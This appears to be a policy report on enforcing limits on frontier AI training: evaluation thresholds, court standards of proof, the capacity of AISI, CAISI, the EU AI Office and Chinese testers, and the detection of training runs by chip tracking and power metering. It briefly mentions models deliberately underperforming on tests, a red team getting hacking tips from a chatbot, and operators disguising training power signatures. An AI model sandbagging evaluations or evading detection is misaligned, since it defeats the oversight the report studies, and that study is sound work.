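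The threefold growth during a legal dispute is in the ability of the best models available, which may include the same developer's next one, while the disputed model stays the same. Other developers also catch up. On its small cyber tasks, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it, and that DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched one from five months before. If a government took six months to order a model off the market, the public might by then be able to download an equally capable one. Testing accounts for little of the delay, because at METR's rate the ability of the best models grows by only about 9% in two weeks.

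Officials could allow for the delay by acting before a model reaches the limit. If the law set the limit at a 50% horizon of 100 hours and the legal process took six months, they would have to act at about 32 hours. If they also allowed for estimates of how long tasks take humans being wrong by a factor of 2.3, they would have to act at about 14 hours, which the best current models have already passed.

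### Judging a model before it exists

Under a ban on training, officials would have to judge a model from the plans for it, smaller models or unfinished versions. Planned compute is easy to check but a poor guide to what the model will be able to do.

Extrapolating from small models with scaling laws works poorly for long tasks. To complete "The Last Ones", a model has to get through all 32 steps. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the attack in fewer than one in a thousand attempts (0.8^32). At 95% per step it succeeds in 19% of attempts, and at 98% in 52%. Testers who counted only completed attacks would see almost none from small models and then a sudden rise with larger ones. The number of steps completed, which AISI also records, would give them better warning, though a real network would not have a fixed list of steps to count.

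Forecasters can instead extend the trend from earlier models, but this has recently proved unreliable. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% horizon on software tasks would rise from about five hours to about 24 by the end of 2026. By early March, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was also very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If experts can't measure a finished model more precisely than that, a forecast for an unfinished one is unlikely to persuade a judge.

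Tests of partly trained versions are the most useful of these methods. Testers could examine a saved checkpoint while the run continues. If it is already over the limit, officials have evidence against an actual system, but a result under the limit gives them little information about the finished model. When AISI tested two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, the later one became the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges. It solved "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and the second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Both checkpoints were apparently close to release, so a model halfway through training could change far more.

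A raw checkpoint would also need some of the later training before its score meant much. A month-long training run leaves time for perhaps two or three rounds of testing, and a three-day run leaves time for none, so the law would have to make the developer pause at set points and wait for the results.

### What would a court accept?

How much proof a government needs depends on what it wants to do. To imprison someone under the Sanders–Casar bill or Sobel's, prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, the claim normally has to be more likely true than not. A regulator that issues its own order has an easier task, because a court reviewing the order mostly asks whether officials reasoned properly from the evidence. Judges also tend to defer to officials on scientific predictions.

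Present evaluations could meet even the criminal standard of proof if the law banned something narrow enough. If it banned any model able to complete "The Last Ones", one success without cheating would prove a violation. If it banned models that succeed at least half the time, AISI's six successes in ten attempts would not be enough, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Testers could narrow that range by running more attempts.

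Section 3 of Sobel's bill seems to require a prosecutor to prove that a system could defeat the army or the police, which would take a much longer chain of inference. American federal judges also screen expert evidence before a jury hears it. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in Daubert v. Merrell Dow, they consider factors including a method's known or potential error rate. An expert could state an error rate for a count of successful attacks on a simulated network, but not for the claim that a training run will produce superintelligence.

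Supporters of a ban would say that a precautionary rule does not need this much evidence. EU regulators, for example, may act on a risk before scientists have fully demonstrated it. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed on that basis in 2002, though it added that a purely hypothetical risk was not enough. Small budgets, simple scaffolds and deliberate underperformance all make a model look weaker than it is, so a model that scores above the limit without cheating is probably over it. Officials would not need an exact measurement either. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that test scores can rank models but can't measure how much more capable one is than another. A ranking would be enough for a rule that halted any model scoring above a named older one until officials had examined it.

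Developers would object that a margin wide enough to cover the errors would catch models already in wide use, and that good scores on tidy, checkable tasks are weak evidence of danger in the world. The ranking of models is also less clear than it sounds, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. These objections are strong against a permanent ban or a prison sentence, but weaker against a halt of a few weeks for further tests, which delays the developer but can be reversed. Present evaluations are probably good enough to justify such a halt for cyber abilities, where the tests are best, but they are not yet good enough to justify one for AI research.

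AI developers hold much of the best evidence on AI research. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026, the company had the right to remove non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A court could order a company to hand over such material and could hear it in private, but the evidence might still be inconclusive. METR's staff saw the removed material and wrote that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations".

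## Who works at the four institutions, and which models may they test?

Judging such evidence takes specialists, and governments employ few of them. Britain's AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and the EU AI Office has 38 people working on AI safety. The American centre, CAISI, probably has a few dozen employees in all. In China, several bodies share the work. AISI and CAISI need a developer's consent to test a model before its release. In September, developers withheld that consent from Britain for more than two weeks because the White House asked them to.

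### Staff and pay

Published counts of staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) differ. AISI put its technical staff at "100+" in June. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a digest of an interview with AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gives about 100 technical experts and about 200 staff in total. A digest is a weak source, but only The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article from May, contradicts it. That article gives "roughly 100 employees", a figure that probably covers only technical staff.

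CAISI is much smaller. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. A third of AISI's 200 staff would be about 67 people, but CAISI's budget suggests it has fewer. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people if it spent the money on nothing else.

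The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team 34. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all 38 went to the AI safety team, it would have 76 people, still well short of AISI's technical staff.

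AISI pays its employees, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year, according to The Star. That is about $195,000, almost exactly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, which IFP uses in its estimates. IFP thinks CAISI would have to pay senior researchers more than that, through special hiring rules. Many people at AISI gave up pay packages worth millions at AI companies, and some call their time there a "tour of duty". Temporary stays suit a research institute that wants fresh knowledge from industry. They would cause more trouble for an enforcement body, because court cases can last for years and it is awkward to rely on a witness who has gone back to an AI company.

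### Money and computing power

AISI's website gives its funding as £66 million a year, but that was the 2025/26 figure. Its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million for each of the next four years, enough to "maintain current operations". The October Budget added £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which does not give a period. If AISI spends the £120 million evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, it will have a total of £100 million (about $134 million) a year. Koopman (2026) reports in *Budget 2026* that the same Budget gave £40 million to a separate National Agentic Security Unit, which is to detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. The unit will not deal with the companies that train those systems.

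CAISI had $15 million in the 2026 fiscal year. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was half of a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising technology. The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so now that fiscal 2026 has ended, on 30 September, CAISI depends on what Congress gives it for 2027.

| Institution | Staff | Yearly funding | How it gets models |
|---|---|---|---|
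| AISI | About 200 (March 2026), over 100 of them technical | £60m planned for 2026/27, before the extra £120m | Voluntary agreements |
| CAISI | Less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | About $15m (fiscal 2026) | Voluntary agreements |
| AI Office | 145 (July 2026), 38 of them in AI safety | Part of the EU budget | Legal powers since August 2026 |

AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputer programme. It can run open-weight models and its own experiments on those machines, but they help less with testing closed models, which normally run on their developers' servers. Someone also has to pay for each test on those servers, and large token budgets make that expensive.

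Developers could pay for this themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered another new British body, the AI Biosecurity Lab, up to £200 million in free use of their models, twice its public funding. That arrangement suits a laboratory that detects diseases, but if an agency policing OpenAI and Anthropic relied on such gifts, the companies could cut its testing short by withdrawing them.

### How much might Congress give CAISI?

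The proposals range from $20 million to $100 million a year. The president's budget request for 2027 includes $27 million for CAISI, of which $16 million would expand its rapid testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress. Officials prepared that request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview.

In the House of Representatives, the AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million for CAISI. Some members wanted more, but they never formally introduced their amendments because House rules do not let a bill authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million (Transformer). The Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise $100 million. Obernolte has said CAISI probably needs close to that every year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

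IFP estimated CAISI's costs from the tasks assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. A minimal centre that could run basic tests for the main risks would cost $26 million a year. A centre able to do all of these tasks would cost $84 million. Of that, $24.6 million would go on developing tests and standards, $13.7 million on running tests and following the field, $10.2 million on sharing results and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. At $350,000 a person, these four amounts would pay for up to about 150 people. The rest would cover support staff, overheads, contracts and computing.

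In cash terms, the $84 million centre would roughly match AISI as it was before the October announcement. IFP also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the share of the government budget that Britain spends on AISI. That comparison is weak because testing a model costs about the same in either country.

IFP's estimate of computing costs looks low, given how many tokens the best models need in AISI's tests. It is 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or about $6 million for the full centre and under $2 million for the minimal one. CAISI would need considerably more if it had to test every large American model often enough to enforce a limit on ability, unless developers covered the running costs.

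None of these tasks includes catching people who break a ban. IFP estimated the cost of a centre that informs policymakers, so even $84 million would not pay for inspectors, investigators or lawyers.

### Testing by agreement

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). It relies on goodwill, which has given it considerable access. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. CISA, the American agency that protects power grids and other critical infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the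 release (IFP).

Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. AISI has a red team, a group that attacks a model's safeguards as a hostile user would. The Star reports that the team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. The team tells the company what it finds, and the company tries to fix the problems. OpenAI therefore gets free testing that it would otherwise have to hire people to do. A ban would remove much of this incentive, because a company training a forbidden model would gain nothing by having officials examine it.

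AISI probably learns less about how developers make their models. Its website mentions privileged access to companies' "development approaches", but The Star reports that companies do not tell AISI's researchers how they train the top models. Both could be true if companies discuss their safety work but not their training. Officials enforcing a ban on training runs would need the information about training that AISI reportedly lacks.

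CAISI's arrangements are also voluntary. On 5 May NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes their terms. CAISI may test a model before and after its release. Developers often supply a version with weakened or no safeguards, because a public model usually refuses dangerous requests and testers can learn little from a refusal about whether the model could have done what was asked. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

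According to Asia Society, OpenAI and Anthropic also have arrangements with CAISI. Its list does not include Meta. All the terms that Edwards describes concern a model that already exists, so a developer could comply fully without ever telling the government about a training run in progress. Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three agreements without explanation (Transformer).

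### The June order and the classified tests

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the cyber abilities of advanced models. It directs the Treasury secretary and the directors of CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency, to build a classified test. They also decide how well a model must do on the test to count as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). CAISI helps coordinate the work but does not lead it.

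The order encourages developers of covered models to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. METR's testing routine takes at least one to two weeks, so 30 days is long enough for a fairly thorough test of a finished model. But participation is voluntary. Asia Society notes that the test deals mainly with cyber risks, so even if every company took part, the government would learn little about whether a model could do AI research on its own. Access is also tied to release, so a developer that kept a model for its own engineers might never have a reason to submit it.

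There are good reasons to keep such a test secret. A published list of the attacks that a model must be able to carry out would help attackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on it. But secrecy also prevents developers from checking whether their models are covered. Some people in the industry dislike the classified process for reasons like this, and others suspect that a voluntary review will turn into a licence.

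The Energy Department has more practice at this than the agencies in the order. Since April 2024 its National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal, has worked with the national laboratories in a Top Secret environment to test whether Anthropic's models can help with nuclear and radiological weapons. Only people who know how to build a weapon can tell whether a model's advice would work, and they can't discuss it on an ordinary company network. The department and Anthropic then developed software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

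Asia Society calls these the only classified evaluations of frontier models that any part of the US government has run on an ongoing basis. They are probably the best American precedent for an official examination that a court would take seriously, though they too depend on Anthropic's cooperation. The examiners' expertise is undisputed, and the question they have to answer is narrow.

### Seventeen days without British access

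In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, Politico reported on 24 September. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position and Britain would again get early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite both reports, write that access returned after 17 days. That is the number of days between the two articles, so the interruption may have been somewhat longer or shorter.

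A wait of 17 days does little damage unless the company releases the model during that time. If American agencies took the full 30 days that the June order allows and the developer released the model on the day they finished, AISI would first see the model at the same time as everybody else, including any criminals who wanted to use it.

AISI had no way to resist. British law did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to hand over anything, and both are American companies that need their own government's goodwill more than Britain's. AISI's memorandum of understanding with CAISI on sharing research and testing did not prevent the White House from making the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI can no longer count on its privileged access. They suggest that it put more effort into other work, such as helping British companies that test AI and researching ways to verify what developers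 do.

A British ban would put far more strain on the arrangement. AISI lost its access even though Britain had just refused to back Sobel's bill and was threatening nobody. If Britain made it a crime to develop superintelligence, a developer's lawyers would probably advise against giving any unreleased model to a British government body, and the US government could well agree with them.

The extra £120 million, which the Treasury announced 13 days after The Telegraph's report, does not address this. Legislation could help with models that companies want to sell in Britain, but the government has mostly continued to rely on requests. On 30 November Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). He also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and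 said that AISI would publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami.

Burnham was responding in part to a four-page letter of 29 November from AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). In the passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors warn that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They do not ask for staff, money or legal powers in those passages, but this is poor evidence of what they want, because civil servants would not usually ask for new powers in a public letter.

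### CAISI's director and its unpublished reports

CAISI has had more trouble with its own government than with the companies. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon and out of favour with several of the president's advisers. The Commerce Department replaced him with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science.

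In June the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials put the new order into effect. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter. He argued that outside researchers build on CAISI's findings and that its public reports on DeepSeek help American companies avoid unsafe Chinese models. He wanted CAISI to keep testing alongside the NSA and to publish as much as possible.

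The US could enforce a ban even if CAISI kept its results secret, because American courts have procedures for classified evidence. Fair enforcement would be harder if the White House could replace CAISI's head within a week. The president already controls most federal enforcement agencies, but a developer with friends in the administration would have an easier time if CAISI's results were secret. A developer without such friends, as Anthropic was this year, could reasonably doubt that CAISI would examine it neutrally.

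The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI and its duties into law, which would make the center harder to abolish or ignore, but it would not oblige anyone to act on CAISI's advice. The Obernolte–Trahan draft goes further and would have CAISI license private auditors. Developers would have to employ one but could disregard the auditor's recommendations.

Transformer compares CAISI unfavourably with AISI. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. This is some evidence that AISI finds more, but CAISI does some of its work in classified settings, and a company would not list a classified finding in a public document. CAISI's staff are certainly capable. Its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended,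 and Transformer writes that many people regard CAISI's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

### Who tests models in China?

China's technical work is spread over several institutions, so no headcount would be directly comparable with those of the other three. The CAC requires companies to register generative AI services and to carry out security assessments of the large models underneath them. It works on these with technical bodies such as CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team. TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, writes the standards. CAICT, a research academy linked to the industry ministry, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, both have practical experience of testing models. In July 2025, the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks.

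TC260 and CNCERT also wrote China's AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. Its second version, from September 2025, covers cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and includes a system for grading risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. Officials drafting a Chinese ban would probably start from it, but they would still have much work to do to turn its list of risks into tests that a model can fail.

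Foreign governments sometimes treat the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as the Chinese equivalent of AISI or CAISI. It is a network of existing institutions. Its founders unveiled it in February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris. The network does not test models itself, but several members do, including CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA seems to have good relations with Chinese developers, but its members' testers do not appear to work as closely with them as CAISI's do with American companies. Chinese testers also seem to lack the links with the security services that would let them examine a model under classified conditions.

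### Do expertise and authority always sit apart?

Asia Society lists five things a government needs to do about frontier models: test them, judge the risks to national security, weigh the effects on industry, talk to other governments and get decisions from its political leaders. In both the United States and China, different agencies do these things and none does all five. Asia Society accepts that mistrust between the two countries is the more basic obstacle to an agreement, but argues that divided bureaucracies can waste opportunities even when leaders want one. Both governments sent diplomats to their first talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and the United States also sent White House staff. The talks lacked people with technical skill or authority over frontier models, and they lapsed after the change of US president.

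When the US government used export controls against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable this year, CAISI had apparently tested the model days earlier, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on what it could do. Transformer found that the decision nevertheless came out of a contest for influence among cabinet members, advisers and business leaders. The people who understood the model best seem to have had little effect on the decision.

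Asia Society itself calls American powers specific to frontier models, such as the power to control a release, "basically non-existent". The phrase "expertise-authority gap" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that another agency already has the authority and lacks only the experts. If Congress moved everyone at CAISI into the NSA, the NSA would be better at testing but would still have no power under the June order to stop a release or a training run. The United States would have to create that authority before deciding which agency should hold it.

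In China the gap depends on the risk. For political content, the CAC has both authority and technical partners, and companies take the agency seriously. For weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the testers have less political standing. The security services have that standing but are not known to test frontier models regularly. The Communist Party could presumably order the testers and security services to work together much faster than Congress could pass a law. Asia Society is less confident, because China's ministries and security services have competing interests in AI and tend to check one another.

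Britain fits the argument badly because AISI's experts are unusually close to power. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, was the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September she became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's interim director earlier this year came from GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. AISI gives its findings to existing regulators and works with the National Cyber Security Centre. When its directors wrote to Burnham, he had the letter published the next day and quoted it to a parliamentary committee.

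AISI can get the government's attention, but the government has little power to act against a developer. Parliament could in principle fix this more easily than Congress could, because the experts, the ministers and the majority needed to pass a law are all within a mile of each other in London. However, the main developers would still not be British.

The EU has combined expertise and authority in the AI Office, and since 2 August the Commission has been able to investigate developers, demand access to their models and fine them. But the AI Office is short of technical staff. It has well under half as many as AISI, and it has to do the legal work as well as everything AISI does with models. It could hire outside testers for some of this and, as Touzet advises, concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A ban would make it easier to concentrate this way, since only a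 handful of companies can afford the largest training runs.

There is also a case for keeping testing separate from enforcement. Aviation has long kept accident investigators separate from the regulator, partly so that pilots and airlines will talk to them. Developers give AISI and CAISI unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, because neither institute can punish them for what it finds. If developers faced fines or prison sentences, they would hand over only what the law required and have lawyers review every answer first.

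Governments may do best to keep a voluntary evaluator and give a regulator its own, smaller group of testers with the power to demand what they need. This would require more specialists than any of these governments now employs. Based on IFP's figures, another 50 would cost about $18 million a year, but recruiting them would be harder than funding them, given what AI companies offer.

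## How would a government find a large training run?

Specialists with the power to demand a model still have to find out, in time, that somebody is training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Officials who missed the training run would then have to search for something that fits on a portable drive, since the parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte.

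A data centre big enough for a large training run is hard to hide, but the run itself is much easier to hide because such data centres also do a lot of work that no ban would cover.

### Chips and megawatts

The European Commission's hardware method for estimating training compute, turned round, gives the number of chips a run needs:

chips = total FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

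Take a run of 10^27 FLOP, ten times the Californian threshold, on H100s. At a utilisation of 40% of peak speed, and with 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, to finish, the sum is

10^27 / (10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 320,000 chips.

A training run of 10^27 FLOP on about 320,000 chips would draw some 450 megawatts, at about 1.4 kilowatts per chip including a share of the servers, network and cooling. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need a hundredth of that, or about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts.

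Newer chips do the same work with far less power. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, in its GB300 version, peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and draws 2.12 kilowatts in total, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. Its successor, Rubin, peaks at 4 × 10^15, and Nvidia fits 40,000 of them into a 100-megawatt data centre, or 2.5 kilowatts each. Those speeds are for numbers stored in 16 bits. Storing them in 8 bits is less precise but raises Rubin's peak to 17.5 × 10^15. DeepSeek already did this for much of its V3 model in 2024.

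| Chip | Chips for 10^27 FLOP | Power | Chips for 10^25 FLOP | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 320,000 | 450 MW | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Blackwell (GB300), 16-bit | 129,000 | 270 MW | 1,300 | 2.7 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 80,000 | 200 MW | 800 | 2 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 18,400 | 46 MW | 184 | 0.46 MW |

The last row is probably an underestimate, since chips tend to reach a smaller share of their peak speed at 8 bits. Even so, a run at the Sanders–Casar threshold could fit into a few of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

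The largest sites have far more power than any of these runs requires. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, ranks them in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). In November, Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, came first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site at Abilene had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch expects about four in five of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which is close enough for this purpose. The 10^27 run would use less than half of New Carlisle's power even on H100s, and between a twentieth and a fifth on Rubin chips.

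Knowing where the big sites are doesn't reveal whether a large training run is happening at one of them. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Epoch estimates that GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a site like that could in principle finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 hours.

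### Finding the buildings

Data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so their cooling equipment is the easiest part to see from above. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how the signs fade as a site shrinks. At 10 megawatts, a data centre needs rows of cooling towers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. At 1 megawatt, it can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or a supermarket. At 100 kilowatts, the whole data centre fits into a 12-metre container. The paper cites a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, though four is a very small sample.

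Better chips make large runs harder to find by satellite, because they do more computation with the same power. Over 90 days, a 10-megawatt building full of H100s could do a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same building full of Rubin chips could do 5 × 10^25 at 16 bits and perhaps 2 × 10^26 at 8 bits. A satellite search would be some help in enforcing a limit of 10^27, but it could miss a run above the 10^26 threshold in the American laws, and it would be close to useless for enforcing MIRI's limit of 10^24.

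Permits and electricity records reveal more. A developer has to apply for a grid connection, usually years ahead, and a site that generates its own power from gas needs permission for the turbines. TechSpot reports that Epoch used land-use maps, turbine permits and pictures of cooling equipment to estimate that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio draws roughly 691 megawatts. Scher and colleagues note that the largest sites also need transmission lines that are visible even in public satellite pictures. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter has a similar power supply and could hide a data centre.

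A utility can also look for customers whose demand hardly changes between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in the world, few enough for inspectors to check. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kilowatts, among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

Epoch AI has no legal powers, but its *AI data centers* puts its September coverage at 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, up from the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July. A government that can order utilities and planning offices to open their files should do much better within its own borders, though it would have more trouble finding a site that someone was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top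 of that range would be difficult.

### Following the chips

Chips are easiest to count where companies make them. Besides TSMC, officials would mainly have to watch the three companies that make the fast memory these chips need and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Chips are harder to trace once they are sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch's finding that it could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Another 1.1 million were in China, and 3.4 million belonged to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million. A million chips in one place would be more than enough for any run in the table, but presumably they are scattered among many owners.

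Epoch relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates because companies often don't publish exact sales, as The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) explains. A government could demand Nvidia's order book, which would supply much of the missing data. But the order book wouldn't show who has a chip two years after its first sale, and smuggled chips leave no formal records, as Barnett notes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the companies that sell data centres their other specialised parts. If a buyer had cooling and network equipment for 50,000 chips but no chips on record, the government would have reason to inspect the site.

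The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling to China, would require a way of checking where exported AI chips are. In one version, a server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the question was sent is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can show whether a chip is in Texas or Shanghai, but not what it is calculating.

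The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March that chip-tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, so this is only his account, but it is easy to believe because the physics is simple.

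In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that senators might add to the annual defence bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that quotes the text a House committee passed in March, shows that the Commerce Department could choose "periodic" audits instead of signals and would have a year to impose any requirement. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, makes the fair point that an owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move the chips first, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. The requirement would also apply only to chips abroad, but most frontier training happens in the United States.

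### Customers, developers and whistleblowers

Many developers rent their chips. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, how many chips the customer has and for how long, and whether they are linked closely enough to work as one machine. Somebody who rents 10,000 linked chips for two months is very likely training a model. But the cloud company normally can't see the customer's code, and the customer may be a shell company. A customer could also divide the work among several providers so that none of them sees anything unusual. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that detecting this is "challenging" unless the providers share information. Banks solve a similar problem with money launderers by reporting suspicious payments to one central office. Cloud companies could do the same, though no government has asked them to set up a general system of this kind for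 AI training.

Officials can learn the planned size of a run before it starts only from the developer's own report, and under a compute limit that size determines whether the run is legal. A developer can lie, but a reporting duty makes the lie itself an offence, and prosecutors would find it far easier to prove that a report was false than that a model would have become a superintelligence.

A frontier run takes a large team, and those employees know even more, including what the run is for. California's law protects staff who report catastrophic risks. Barnett adds that few researchers worldwide can advance the frontier, so a secret programme that hired many of them would probably attract attention. Whistleblowers are likely to matter most at large companies with open cultures. A small site has few employees who could report it, and staff at a military site would risk prison by talking.

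### Telling training from ordinary use

During training, thousands of chips calculate in step for a fraction of a second, stop to exchange results, and then begin again. Their power use drops by about 30% during each exchange, so the whole building's electricity demand rises and falls regularly, roughly once a second. Chips that answer users' questions start and finish at different moments, so their demand varies irregularly.

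Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether an inspector could detect the beat in a training run's power use with a meter on the supply cable. The beat drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a tone as its frequency changes. On simulated data, it found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of cases where there was no run. The meter needs only two readings a second and can stay under the inspector's control, whereas a monitor inside the operator's hardware requires some trust in the operator.

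The researchers then tested eight ways for an operator to disguise the beat. Only one worked well, and its strongest form hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of such runs, at a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the computation needed to get an equally good model by 93% to 267%. If officials ran the day-long test once at each of 1,325 large data centres, they would expect about one false alarm, which even today's small agencies could handle.

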